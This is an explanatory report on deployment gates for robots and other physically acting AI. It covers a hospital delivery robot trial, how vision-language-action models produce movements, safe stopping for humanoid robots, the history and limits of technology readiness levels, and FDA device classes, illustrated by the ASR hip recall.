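# Staged Deployment Gates for Robots and Other Physically Acting AI

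## What a deployment gate is and why machines that act need one

A deployment gate is a decision point at which someone must show specified evidence before a machine may work with more freedom, near more people or under less supervision. A stage is the period between two gates, with fixed limits on what the machine may do and near whom. Aerospace engineers, medical device regulators and drug developers have used gates for decades. Regulators and companies now have to decide what gates should look like for physically acting AI agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out actions through a body such as a robot or a vehicle. Many engineers call these systems embodied AI.

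### A robot that works in the laboratory

*Nurses’ Evaluation of a Service Robot for Inpatient Care* (Friese, Klebbe and Heimann-Steinert, 2026) describes a test of a delivery robot in a mock ward, set up in a laboratory at the Charité hospital in Berlin with a nurses' office, two patient rooms and a storeroom. The robot is 175 cm tall, weighs 133 kg and drives at no more than 1.4 km/h. A nurse gives it a job through a phone app and loads its tray. It drives to the room, rings a bell and waits for the patient to confirm. If something blocks its way, it slows down and tries to steer around it, and if that fails, it stops until the path is clear. Thirty nurses tried the robot, taking turns as nurse and patient, and they liked it, with a median usability score of 20 out of a maximum of 21.

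*So soll dieser Roboter künftig Pflegekräfte entlasten und Patienten unterhalten* (Müller, November 2026) reports that the Charité, the Fraunhofer research institute IPA and the manufacturer, pi4_robotics, plan to fit the next model, which is meant for real wards, with a gripper arm, extra sensors and object-recognition software. The robot should then be able to open doors, cupboards and drawers, check stocks by camera and fetch what is missing. This could save time for nurses, who spend about 15 percent of their working time on logistics, according to Fraunhofer.

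The Berlin study was designed to measure whether nurses would want to use the robot, and its results cannot justify the move. Participants followed scripts that included a misunderstood order and a "patient" with a walker or wheelchair, but nobody in the room was ill. Pairs of nurses came for sessions of about 90 minutes, so the whole study totaled about 22 hours, including training, which is less than a single day on a ward.

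A real ward is also messier. For *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration* (2026), researchers watched nurses at a large New England medical centre for 53 hours and listed 78 barriers to robots and similar technology. They saw spills on the floor, a full rubbish bag in a doorway and tangled cables, and heard that Wi-Fi did not reach the corners of the emergency department. One patient asked for a walker, set off for the toilet, and halfway there wanted a wheelchair instead. The emergency department had spent $23,000 tethering its cables together, but within about two weeks staff had cut many of them apart with surgical shears. The researchers concluded that robots currently suit background and auxiliary jobs. Developers can use the list to see what a robot will meet on a ward, but only trials there could show how often it would fail.

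*Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from a panel of vehicle and robotics engineers, turns this into a general rule that readiness for deployment is a separate milestone from the success of a prototype. A gate makes that milestone explicit.

### The parts of a gate

Whoever sets a gate has to settle seven things, preferably before anyone sees the test results.

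One element of a deployment gate is the system being judged, which has to be the whole configuration, including the machine's body, sensors, software version and any staff who help it remotely. The Berlin prototype carried a tray that a nurse loaded. A robot with an arm that opens drawers is a different configuration, so the nurses' good opinion of the tray does not apply to the arm.

The operating domain is the stated set of places, conditions, tasks and people for which someone approves the system. Engineers who work on driverless cars call it the "operational design domain". "Hospital wards" is probably too broad a domain to be useful. The scoping review *Assistive robotic systems in nursing care* summarises a study by Mutlu and Forlizzi of an autonomous delivery robot on an acute internal medicine ward and an obstetrics unit. Acceptance differed between the two, and staff on the internal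 medicine ward, where the robot interrupted the daily routine, hardly tolerated it. A narrow domain can make even quite a fast machine practical. *Impact of smart and digital transformation on pharmacy intravenous admixture services* describes a hospital robot that already carries infusions at 2.0 metres per second, about five times the Berlin robot's top speed. Staff load its boxes and pick a department on a screen, and it follows a preprogrammed route.

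The evidence is whatever the applicant must submit, such as test results, operating records and analyses of what could go wrong. The threshold is how good that evidence has to be. People tend to argue about the evidence and leave the threshold vague, which allows almost any result to count as a pass. One common kind of evidence is the intervention rate, which is how often a human stops, corrects or takes over from the machine. A low rate may mean that the robot is capable, or that a bored supervisor failed to step in. Developers often assemble their evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a ward robot, the top claim might be that it will not knock over a patient. Narrower claims would support it, for instance that the robot detects a person lying on the floor and that it can stop within a given distance, each with its own tests.

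Someone must then decide, whether that is the manufacturer, the hospital or a public regulator. Who decides matters because the party that pays for a delay is seldom the one that gets hurt.

Passing a gate moves a robot to a new stage, and the gate must specify that stage's limits: how many rooms the robot may work in, during which hours, at what speed, and who walks alongside it. Such limits can make a robot considerably safer with little effort. For example, a 133 kg robot moving at 1.4 km/h (about 0.39 metres per second) has about 10 joules of kinetic energy. At 2.0 metres per second it would have 266 joules, because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed.

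The last requirement is a stopping rule, a condition fixed in advance that halts a trial or deployment. A good stopping rule also names the earlier stage to which the machine returns. If nobody has written the rule beforehand, the operator will have to improvise one after an accident, with money and reputation at stake.

### Three questions that gates confuse

People use a gate to judge three different things, often without noticing that they differ: whether the machine works, how much harm it could do, and how many people it will expose to that harm while we find out. Exposure here means the amount of use in which harm could occur, counted in hours, miles, tasks or people.

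A rough formula shows how they fit together:

expected harm in a stage = exposure × chance of a harmful event per use × severity of that event

Suppose a delivery robot injures someone in one of every 10,000 deliveries. On average, a stage of 1,000 deliveries would then cause 0.1 injuries, while releasing the same robot for 100,000 deliveries would cause ten. Nobody knows the injury rate at the start, which is why early stages limit the number of deliveries while evidence comes in.

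A robot's performance is a limited guide to the harm it might cause. A robot arm that fetches the right gloves 99 times in 100 works well by most standards, but its one failure could leave gloves on the wrong shelf or tear an infusion line out of a patient's arm, and the success rate would be the same in both cases. Conversely, a slow cart may be useless at its job and still hurt hardly anyone.

Each of the three older systems mainly addresses one of these questions. Technology readiness levels rate whether a technology works, medical device classes sort devices by possible harm, and clinical trial phases control how many people face an unproven treatment. Problems arise when someone uses the answer to one question to answer another, as when a company cites successful demonstrations as proof of safety.

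### How a vision-language-action model moves a robot

Programmers gave the infusion robot its routes, but robots now under development increasingly run on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes the usual design.

The model has three components. A vision encoder converts each camera image into a few hundred tokens, which are lists of numbers. A language model, with 2 to 7 billion adjustable parameters in the open versions, processes those tokens together with the words of the instruction. An action module then converts the result into a "chunk", a short run of movement commands for the arm and gripper. Some models choose each command from 256 possible values, much as a chatbot chooses its next word. Others start with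 random numbers and refine them over a few passes into a smooth path. An ordinary controller then drives the motors to carry out the commands.

Developers usually build such a model by taking one that has already learned from billions of web images with text and training it further on recordings of robots performing tasks. This is how the robot can respond sensibly when asked to "fetch two packs of compresses" from a cupboard it has never encountered. It also means that the model has no hand-written rule about infusion lines, so any care the robot takes around them comes from its training or from a separate safety layer.

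A robot's command rate can mislead a tester about how often the robot responds to new images. In a worked example in *Physical AI*, a robot receives 50 commands a second in chunks of 50, and the model needs 100 milliseconds to produce a new chunk. If the robot plays out each chunk in full, the model takes account of a fresh image only about once a second, and the last command in the chunk is based on an image more than a second old. A machine moving at 2.0 metres per second covers over two metres in that time. Developers can shorten the gap by running only the first part of each chunk before replanning, but this takes more computing. If a gate covers hazards such as a patient stepping out of a doorway, testers should ask for the age of the image behind each command, because the command rate doesn't show it.

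### Where older gates come under strain

Approvals for older machines could list every task the machine would perform. With a vision-language-action model, the user types or speaks the task, so no list can be complete. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that this makes exhaustive testing infeasible, and that safety has split into several problems. Action safety covers collisions, forces and joint limits, and engineers understand it fairly well. Decision safety concerns whether the action makes sense; for example, a robot can place a soft toy on a hot stove without hitting anything. Human-centred safety concerns whether people can predict and rightly trust what the robot does. A collision filter cannot recognise when handing someone a knife is dangerous, and a language model that might recognise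 this lacks the real-time control needed to prevent a collision. Evidence that a robot is safe in one of these ways therefore does not show that it is safe in the others. An approver can still restrict the operating domain to a short list of tasks, but then something must block all other tasks.

Updates are another difficulty. Retraining the model can change its behaviour on tasks developers didn't mean to affect, and *Physical AI* warns that an average improvement may hide a substantial loss on one robot configuration. Even if the model's weights stay the same, a changed camera crop or a reversed sign on the gripper command can make a previously correct model behave incorrectly. An approval that names "the robot" without specifying its versions soon no longer matches the machine in use.

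A user can often catch a wrong sentence on a screen before acting on it, but a robot's mistake can cause harm that nobody can undo, such as a fall that breaks an elderly patient's hip. Severe failures are also rare in the recordings from which these models learn, as Kim and colleagues point out, so there is the least data on the most harmful mistakes.

### When the stop button is itself a hazard

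For a cart, a deployment gate can mostly rely on a supervisor pressing the emergency stop, because a cart without power stands still. The Berlin robot has a stop button on each side.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens, 2026) explains why cutting the power fails as a safety measure for a robot on two legs. Machine safety standards treat the unpowered state as the safe one, but a walking humanoid that loses power falls over, possibly onto the person who pressed the stop button. Its safe state is standing, which requires working motors, sensors and software. The paper calls this the fail-passive gap. Stopping too abruptly can also topple the robot, and if the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to put that foot down first.

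They built a work cell for a small humanoid, the Unitree G1, and guarded its open side with a light curtain, a sensor that trips when someone crosses a beam. From the trip to a stable stand took about 1.1 seconds at worst, and the robot's own stopping motion accounted for 0.3 to 1.0 seconds. The standard formula for placing such a curtain is

S = K × T + C

where S is the distance from the curtain to the hazard, K is a walking person's speed (1,600 mm per second), T is the total stopping time and C allows for a hand that reaches through before the sensor trips. With T at 1.1 seconds, the first term alone comes to 1.76 metres, in a workspace that measured 3 metres by 1.5. And the robot may be walking towards the person.

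Ding and colleagues cut the robot's communications in 12 trials, and each time it came to a balanced stand within 1.3 seconds. These trials are not enough for certification. Engineers can calculate a rate of about 1.45 dangerous failures per billion hours for the pair of switches that cut power in a conventional machine, but nobody has such a figure for the balancing software, so the researchers do not claim certified safety for the complete robot.

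Whether a robot can stop safely also depends on when the stop begins. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) assign each state of the robot a probability that, if the stop begins now, the robot will reach a stable stance within a time limit without a fall, a forbidden collision or an overstretched joint. A state counts as stoppable if this probability exceeds a chosen threshold. They trained a monitor in simulation to estimate the probability continuously, so that the robot can begin its stop before it enters a state from which no safe stop exists. Past that point, according to *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026), a controlled fall can be better than a forced attempt to stay upright. The stopping method in that paper succeeded from 96.4 percent of 179,650 simulated starting positions and failed from roughly 6,500.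 Those positions came from recorded movements outside the training data, so the figure does not predict the failure rate on a factory floor or a hospital ward.

Robots without legs can also cause harm when they stop or lose power. An arm without brakes may drop the patient it is supporting if its motors lose power, and a cart that halts in a doorway can block a resuscitation team. A gate for such machines has to specify the safe state for each task and require proof that the robot can reach it from the middle of a step or lift.

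## Technology readiness levels as a measure of maturity

A technology readiness level (TRL) rates a technology's demonstrated maturity from 1, for a principle on paper, to 9, for successful use in the field. Space agencies, weapons buyers and research funders use the scale, so it is an obvious candidate for judging whether a robot is ready to leave the laboratory.

### From NASA to research grants

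Stanley Sadin, at NASA headquarters, devised the first version of the technology readiness scale in 1974. Héder (2017), in *From NASA to EU*, traces the idea to the flight readiness review, the round of checks before a launch. In 1969, NASA's planners wanted a similar review of whether the technology for a space station was ready. During the 1970s, managers of new missions tried to reuse inventions from Apollo and other programmes, but the handovers too often failed. NASA compared the failures with the successes and found that the successful inventions had been close to flight condition before the handover.

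In 1989, Sadin and two colleagues published formal definitions of seven levels, ending with a system proven adequate in space. These replaced loose labels such as "feasibility" and "development". The three also set different minimum levels for different parts. Electronic circuits could be used on a mission at level 5, after ground tests in simulated conditions, but a propulsion system needed level 6 and preferably 7. John Mankins, also of NASA, added two more levels for finished systems, and NASA was using all nine by 1991.

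The US Department of Defense adopted the scale after the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended it in 1999. The department endorsed the levels in 2001 and produced a handbook for assessors in 2003, according to its *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023). US law now bars a major weapons programme from passing "Milestone B", where full engineering development begins, until an official certifies that its technology has worked in a "relevant environment".

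A group of industry representatives advised the EU in 2011 to apply the scale to its research funding. From 2014, parts of the EU's Horizon 2020 programme used it to set the scope of projects. Under a call for proposals on paper-based electronics, for example, projects were to start at level 3 and aim for level 5.

### What each level demands

The table condenses the evidence for hardware in GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020). A breadboard is a rough assembly of parts for testing.

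| Level | What developers have shown | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles | Published research on the principles behind the technology |
| 2 | A concept for an application | Papers that outline the application, with supporting analysis |
| 3 | Proof of concept for a critical function | Laboratory measurements, compared with predictions |
| 4 | Components or breadboard working in a laboratory | Breadboard test results, with an estimate of how they differ from the goals for the final system |
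| 5 | Components or breadboard working in a relevant environment | Tests with supporting equipment in simulated operating conditions, and an account of how those differ from real ones |
| 6 | Prototype working in a relevant environment | Tests of a prototype close to the final performance, weight and volume, with any unsolved problems |
| 7 | Prototype working in the operational environment | Results from real operating conditions, compared with expectations |
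| 8 | Finished system qualified | Tests of the final configuration across the expected range of conditions |
| 9 | Finished system proven in use | Reports from successful operations |

GAO's *Best Practices* (1999), from the audit that brought the scale to the Pentagon, illustrates the levels with an aircraft radio. The radio is at level 3 when analysis and tests of an element such as a circuit support the idea. At level 5, all its basic elements work together on a sheet of plywood with hand-wired connections. It reaches level 6 when a generic model works in the laboratory. At level 7, engineers put the parts in a case resembling the final design and test it aboard a substitute aircraft. At level 8, they install the finished radio in the intended cockpit and test it with the surrounding equipment. The radio reaches level 9 after it has worked on several test missions.

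Levels 5 and 6 matter most for a robot. At these levels, testing moves from ordinary laboratory conditions to a relevant environment, which GAO defines as one that simulates the most important and most stressing aspects of the real setting. Someone has to choose those aspects, which for a hospital robot would probably include wet floors, blocked doorways and Wi-Fi dead spots. Testing a breadboard in that environment is enough for level 5, but level 6 requires a prototype close to the finished machine.

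At level 7, testers move the prototype into the operational environment, where they no longer control what happens. A mock ward contains only the difficulties its designers thought of, so it may leave out problems that occur on a real ward, such as a visitor parking a pushchair in front of the charging station.

Readiness levels rank maturity but don't measure how much work separates one level from the next. According to Mankins, costs multiply from level to level and peak at level 8. Héder also cites a chief scientist at Boeing who found in 2008 that most projects reached level 6 before the company had committed 10 percent of the total funds. A robot at level 6 may therefore have most of its expensive work ahead of it.

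The readiness scale has a separate list of evidence for software, which is hard to apply to a robot's model. At level 4, for instance, developers may show a prototype that processes "fully representative data sets". They could perhaps assemble such data for a robot that makes deliveries in one building, but nobody knows what a representative set would contain for a robot that accepts any spoken request.

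### How an assessment works

The scale only defines the levels, so assessors must decide which one a technology has reached. GAO divides this assessment into five steps.

The programme's manager first writes a plan and recruits a team, usually of three to five experts from outside the programme, who sign statements of independence. The team and the manager agree in advance which definitions apply, what counts as sufficient evidence, how many tests a rating needs and how to record disagreements.

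Assessors next identify the critical technologies. A technology is critical if the system needs it to meet its requirements and it is new or put to a new use. They usually break the system into parts and ask two sets of questions about each. Technical questions include whether the part is new, modified or bound for an unfamiliar environment. Programme questions cover whether a poor understanding of the part could affect cost, schedule or performance. A part becomes a candidate if at least one answer in each set is "yes". In a ward robot with an arm, the wheels would probably not be candidates, but the model used to open drawers would be. An ordinary depth camera might be one too, if it has never been used among glass doors and shiny bed rails.

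A team can undermine the whole assessment by leaving a critical technology off the list of those to be rated. When the US Navy assessed its $126 billion Columbia-class submarine programme in 2015, it omitted several technologies that GAO considered critical. Even if every rating on the list was correct, Congress would still have seen too little of the risk.

For each critical technology, the team then reads test reports, interviews the people who ran the tests, and checks that the test article and test environment were close enough to the real system and its operating environment. Tests need enough repetitions for the results to be statistically significant. If the evidence falls short, the team asks for more or declines to give a rating. When it rates several technologies as a group, it gives the group the level of the least mature one, because an average would hide that weakness.

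In the fourth step, the team writes a report that gives the evidence for every rating. Managers check the facts and reply in writing, and any dissent goes into the record. If the report shows that a technology is too immature, decision-makers can wait, relax the requirement, switch to an alternative or commission a maturation plan, which sets out the work, money and time needed to reach the target level. A good plan includes a backup. When the Navy's P-8A patrol aircraft entered development, none of its four critical technologies was mature, but the programme had identified a mature substitute for each.

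Ratings also become outdated, and the experts GAO consulted said they stay useful for one to six months, depending on how fast the technology changes. If a developer retrains a robot's model every few weeks, a rating could be out of date before the decision-maker receives the report.

### The 1999 audit

The best-known evidence for the scale is the audit that GAO carried out between March 1998 and June 1999. It covered 23 technologies, of which 19 came from five weapons programmes and four from Ford and the satellite maker Hughes. The auditors asked the managers of each technology to rate its maturity at the point when it had joined a product or weapons programme. They then compared the ratings with what happened to costs and schedules. Four products had gone far enough to show results:

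| Product | Levels at the start | Cost growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army anti-armour submunition | 2 to 3 | 88% | 62% |
| Comanche helicopter | 3 to 5 | 101% | 120% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Ford Jaguar car | 8 | None | None |

The submunition was a small weapon designed to find distant tanks by their sound. Everything else in it depended on its acoustic sensor, which existed only in paper studies when the Army launched the programme. The Army took more than six years to build a prototype. The weapon's four other key technologies started at readiness level 3. Ford, by contrast, worked on voice controls for over ten years and had them at level 8 before putting them in the new Jaguar.

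This evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Managers gave the ratings afterwards, when many of them knew how the product had turned out, and GAO had picked the companies for their success. Four products is also a very small sample, and changes in scope and funding unrelated to immature technology set back the Comanche. A comparison within the Comanche programme is more persuasive, because those changes affected the whole helicopter. Its engine and rotor, which started at level 5, caused less trouble than the avionics and infrared sensor, which started at level 3. The audit gives good reason to think that immature technology leads to overruns, but it can't show how large the effect is.

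GAO recommended that the Pentagon wait until a technology reaches level 7 before committing to develop and produce a weapon that uses it. It also wanted programme managers to have the power to refuse immature technology, as managers at Ford did. Ford's Jaguar team had turned down a night-vision system at level 8 because it cost too much.

### Passing the gate anyway

A rating achieves little if nobody acts on it. Future Combat Systems was an Army plan for 14 weapon systems joined by an information network. GAO reported that 42 of the programme's 44 critical technologies were still immature in March 2008. By then the Army had spent five years and $12 billion on the programme and was halfway through its schedule and budget. GAO had warned the Army nine years earlier, when it recommended using mature technology. The programme ended in 2011. GAO attributes this to its cost, the Army's buying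 strategy and weak oversight, as well as the immature technology.

The 1999 audit convincingly explains this kind of decision. The Pentagon's research organisations could usually fund a technology only to level 5, while 79 percent of the research and development budget went to specific weapons. The easiest way to pay for maturing an idea was therefore to put it into a weapons programme. Programmes competed for funds by promising unique performance, which favoured unproven technology. A manager who asked for an extra year to fix a problem could lose the money for the next phase.

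The law requires a demonstration in a relevant environment, which corresponds to level 6, one level below GAO's recommendation. As of 2020, the deciding official could waive this requirement on national security grounds, but had to explain the waiver to Congress in writing within 30 days. GAO also mentions anecdotal reports that managers under budget or schedule pressure had influenced the ratings.

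Robot companies are likely to face similar temptations. A start-up may need revenue from its first customer to pay for tests that should be done before it sells to anyone. Independent assessors help with the rating, but someone also needs the authority to block deployment and a budget that can cover the delay.

### Parts, environments and dates

Even an accurate rating can mislead, because it usually describes one technology and people apply it to the whole machine. The Comanche helicopter's avionics were supposed to replace separate radios and navigation equipment with modules that shared a processor, but the contractor struggled to make several modules work at once within the size and weight limits. A robot's camera, arm and model may each have a long record of success, but the robot will still drop things if the command from the model to the gripper has a reversed sign.

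Researchers at the Stevens Institute of Technology proposed a remedy in 2006. They calculate a system readiness level from the TRLs and from ratings of each connection between technologies on an integration readiness scale. This at least makes assessors examine the connections. However, GAO notes that the method has a shorter track record than ordinary assessments, and a single combined score can hide a weak connection.

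The term "relevant environment" also causes problems. GAO acknowledges that organisations and disciplines use it differently, and developers have an interest in a definition that is easy to meet. Even with the same definition, one assessor could call the Charité's mock ward a relevant environment and award the delivery robot level 6, while a stricter one could object that the ward had no real patients.

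Héder argues that this vagueness grew as the scale spread. NASA defined the levels, assessed its own inventions and knew they would be used in space, where conditions hardly change. The EU extended the scale to fields from nanotechnology to information technology, mostly without assessment guidelines for each field. The separate pass criteria for circuits and engines also disappeared. EURAXESS, the EU's portal for researchers, describes the level as "self-declared" and notes that it may differ between sectors. An applicant whose grant depends on starting at level 5 can therefore decide that the project is at level 5. Hardly any projects under the new rules had finished when Héder wrote, so he could show that the safeguards were missing but not how much harm this did.

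Héder also points out that a technology can lose maturity without changing. SHA-1, a method for creating digital fingerprints of files, was safe when it appeared in 1995. By 2015, rented computers had become so cheap that forging a fingerprint cost roughly $100,000, and the method was obsolete. Héder concludes that a rating in information technology is meaningful only when given with an environment and a date. The same applies to a robot on a hospital ward, where the beds, the floor or the mix of patients can change.

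### The scale and safety

Defenders of TRLs can fairly reply that much of this criticism faults the scale for failing at something it was never meant to do. The Pentagon adopted it to control cost and delay, and the 1999 audit examined those outcomes. GAO describes an assessment as a way to identify risks, not to measure how risky a project is, and says it is "not a pass/fail exercise". On this view, a company that presents level 9 as proof of safety is misusing the scale.

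Héder finds obvious references to the 1986 Challenger disaster in the 1989 paper, although it never names the shuttle. He believes the accident gave NASA a strong reason to want a safer way of developing technology. The scale could help by keeping unproven parts off a spacecraft, but none of its nine levels specifies a failure rate or a limit on harm. The radio reached level 9 after several successful missions, and a robot that injures one patient in 10,000 deliveries would very probably complete as many missions without injuring anyone.

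Defenders who reply that the scale does not certify safety should accept that a regulator who uses it needs a second kind of evidence. The Pentagon has been adding scales for matters that TRLs miss. According to the Department of Defense's *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025), it had no comparable measure of whether a technology is ready for its human users until it adopted human readiness levels in August 2025. *TMaF Quick Start Packet* (2026), from MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, sets TRLs beside four other measures, which cover manufacturing, the commitment of buyers, the match with a funded requirement, and whether soldiers are willing and able to adopt the technology. A software scale is still listed as "coming soon".

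### A version for machine learning

The most developed adaptation for AI is *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*, by Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2022). They keep the numbered levels and the review at each step, but add a level 0 for research on first principles and give every component a "card" that records its data, tests, known weaknesses and intended use. The main change is that a component can return to an earlier level, which they call a "switchback". A switchback may follow a failed review or a problem that appears during integration, and some are planned from the start.

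A readiness scale that makes planned returns to lower levels routine suits machine learning better than one that only moves upward. Suppose a robot opens drawers reliably in trials but fails when a hospital installs cupboards with recessed handles. The developer needs new recordings and further training, which is work for a much lower level, and the changed model must then repeat the later tests. Under the older scale, a manager might treat this as an embarrassing demotion and be tempted to patch the problem on site.

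Ratings could also go down under the older system. After the contractor did more testing, the builders of a US weather satellite found that one of its technologies was less mature than they had thought. Lavin and colleagues add a procedure for returning a system to an earlier level and recording why. Their framework still leaves each project to decide how often a system may fail, and how many people it may put at risk, before anyone sends it back. Newer readiness scales for embodied AI also have to address these limits on failure and risk, because a robot can injure someone before anyone does so.

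### One robot at several levels

Imagine a hospital robot with one body and one vision-language-action model, and suppose that it has this record:

| Task and place | Record | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Carry linen on ward A | A year of routine service | 9 |
| Fetch gloves from a drawer on ward A | Two-week trial of a prototype arm on the ward | 7 |
| Carry linen on ward B, which has a ramp and poor Wi-Fi | Prototype tests in a mock-up with both | 6 |
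| Hand a cup to a patient | Bench tests of the arm and gripper | 4 |
| Steady a patient who is standing up | A concept with supporting calculations | 2 |

The model's weights are the same in every row. The levels differ because a rating describes what people have demonstrated, which varies from place to place. GAO's rules support this reading, since a familiar technology becomes critical again when its function or environment changes.

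A brochure could truthfully describe one component of this robot as "TRL 9". If assessors rated a group of components at the level of its least mature member, the whole robot would be at level 2, but that rating wouldn't help a hospital that only needs the robot to move linen. A useful rating would specify the task, the site, the exact configuration and the date, and an updated model would need a new rating.

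This works while the list of tasks is short. Once nurses can ask for anything in their own words, every unfamiliar request is an unrated task, and the hospital can no longer use the lowest level on the list to judge how immature the robot's next action may be. The hospital could require each task to reach level 6 before a supervised ward trial and have the robot refuse everything else. It would then know that someone had tried the permitted tasks under realistic conditions, but it would still have to find out what happens to the patient when one of them goes wrong.

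## Medical device classes as a way of matching evidence to risk

Since 1976 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has sorted medical devices into three classes by their risk to patients, and a device's class largely determines how much evidence its manufacturer must produce before selling it. The law covers products intended to diagnose or treat disease or to affect the body, so a robot that carries linen is probably not a medical device, while one that steadies patients might be. Whether or not a robot is covered, fifty years of clearances and recalls give a good idea of what happens when a regulator tries to match evidence to risk.

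### Classes and routes to market

The FDA has defined about 1,700 generic types of device and assigned each to a class, so a manufacturer usually looks up a device's class instead of arguing for one. The class depends on the device's intended use and its risk to patients and users. The FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device* gives the example of a scalpel, whose intended use is to cut tissue. If the label recommends the scalpel for incisions in the cornea, that more specific use can also affect the class.

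Class I contains the lowest-risk devices, such as tongue depressors. They are subject only to general controls, which require the manufacturer to register its factory, list the device, follow good manufacturing practice and label the product properly. Class II, which includes powered wheelchairs and infusion pumps, can add special controls such as a performance standard or a patient registry. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, sustain life, are implanted or could pose an unreasonable risk of injury.

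Most devices reach the US market by one of four routes, which FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* sets out:

| Route | Devices | What the manufacturer must show before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Most of Class I, some of Class II | Nothing, though general controls still apply |
| 510(k) clearance | Most of Class II, some of Class I | "Substantial equivalence" to a predicate, a device already on the market |
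| De Novo classification | New types with low or moderate risk and no predicate | That general controls, with special controls if needed, reasonably assure safety and effectiveness |
| Premarket approval | Class III | Valid scientific evidence of safety and effectiveness, normally including clinical data |

A device without a predicate automatically falls into Class III, but the manufacturer can file a De Novo request to show that the device belongs in a lower class. If the request succeeds, the device can itself become a predicate, according to FDA training slides.

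Few medical devices go through premarket approval. *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), an independent review that the FDA commissioned from the Institute of Medicine, put the share at 1 percent of devices entering the market. About a third came through 510(k) clearance, and 67 percent were exempt from both. Approval can also rest on fairly weak trials. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) cites a finding that only 27 percent of the studies behind approved cardiovascular devices were randomised.

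A manufacturer that needs clinical data must pass a separate gate before collecting them. An investigational device exemption allows doctors to use an unapproved device on patients in a study. An ethics board has to approve the study, and so does the FDA if the device poses a significant risk. This is the part of device law that most resembles a supervised ward trial of a robot, since the study has a protocol, named sites and patients who have consented.

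### How the ASR hip got its clearance

An artificial hip has a cup fixed in the pelvis and a ball on a stem in the thigh bone. In the ASR, made by the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary DePuy, the cup and the ball were both cobalt-chromium alloy, so metal moved against metal. The FDA's file on the ASR, which includes DePuy Orthopaedics' *510(k) Summary* (2005), shows how a clearance works.

DePuy first identified the device's type, a metal-on-metal hip with an uncemented cup. Regulation put this type in Class III, which normally requires premarket approval. But hips of this type were already on sale in 1976, and Congress had let such older types use the 510(k) route until the FDA called for approval applications, which it had not yet done for these hips.

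The company then named as its predicates another of its own metal-on-metal cups, a competing hip implant from Wright Medical, and a set of ball heads and connecting sleeves that the FDA had cleared in 1997.

DePuy then argued that the new device was equivalent to the predicate. The law requires a new device to have the same intended use as its predicate. It must also have the same technological characteristics, or the manufacturer must show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate despite the differences, and that the differences raise no different questions of safety. The FDA may demand clinical data at this point. DePuy's summary bases its argument on similarities in design, materials and intended use, and describes no study in patients.

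On 5 August 2005, the FDA replied that the ASR hip was substantially equivalent and that DePuy could market it. The letter contained no finding that it was safe.

Three years later DePuy applied to sell a larger version, the ASR XL. The biggest cup grew from 62 to 70 millimetres and the biggest ball from 55 to 63. This time DePuy listed seven predicates, including the ASR itself, and said the change was "simply being made to add additional cup sizes". Innolitics' *K080991*, an online copy of the file, shows that the FDA received the application on 7 April 2008 and cleared it on 2 July, again without clinical data.

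### Ninety-five ancestors

Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced the ASR XL's predicates, and their predicates in turn, and found 95 devices spanning more than five decades, including 52 cup components and 15 heads and sleeves. According to *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists, the chain led back to three metal-on-metal hips from before 1976. Manufacturers had long since discontinued all three because patients needed them replaced much more often than other hips.

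This could happen because equivalence is a comparison with an earlier device, and most predicates had never been tested themselves. A company could also base its claim of equivalence on features from several devices. The ASR XL's metal-on-metal bearing, surface and large head each resembled something in an earlier hip implant, but no earlier implant had combined them. Ardaugh and colleagues call this a "split predicate". Even a device its maker had recalled could serve as a predicate, unless the FDA or a court had formally forced it off the market.

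Drift can occur even if every comparison is honest. Suppose each new version of a device fails 5 percent more often than the last, a difference too small for bench tests to detect. After 20 versions, the failure rate relative to the original is

1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.65

The device now fails more than two and a half times as often, though each manufacturer truthfully reported finding no difference. Robot software is especially prone to this because a developer may release 20 versions in a year. The remedy is to test some versions against a fixed standard or the original, as well as against their immediate predecessor.

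Problems with the ASR showed up in national registries, which follow nearly every hip replacement patient in a country. The Australian registry reported in September 2008 that surgeons had to replace the ASR unusually often. DePuy withdrew it in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand". In 2010 the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13 percent of ASR patients needed a repeat operation within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the ASR worldwide that August.

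By then about 93,000 patients had received an ASR, according to *Living with a recalled implant*. If the British rate applied to all of them, that would mean roughly 12,000 repeat operations within five years. The estimate is rough because the 93,000 includes patients who received a second version of the implant, which resurfaced the ball of the joint instead of replacing it. Failures also continued after five years. *The 10-year outcomes of the ASR XL Acetabular System* (Jin, Ran and colleagues, 2019) found that surgeons at one Chinese hospital had replaced 18 of 74 ASR hips after an average of just over seven years.

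Ardaugh and colleagues think a clinical trial might have exposed the problem, since the Australian data showed a difference after nine months. This seems right, but a small trial would have taken years. By a standard calculation, a trial with about 120 patients in each group would have had roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 3 to 13 percent after five years. Getting an answer sooner would have required more patients, but the risk would still have fallen on a few hundred people instead of 93,000.

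### What recalls can and cannot prove

The ASR is one bad case among tens of thousands of clearances, so both critics and defenders of the 510(k) route have turned to recall statistics. The FDA's recall classes run in the opposite order to its device classes, so Class I recalls are the most serious.

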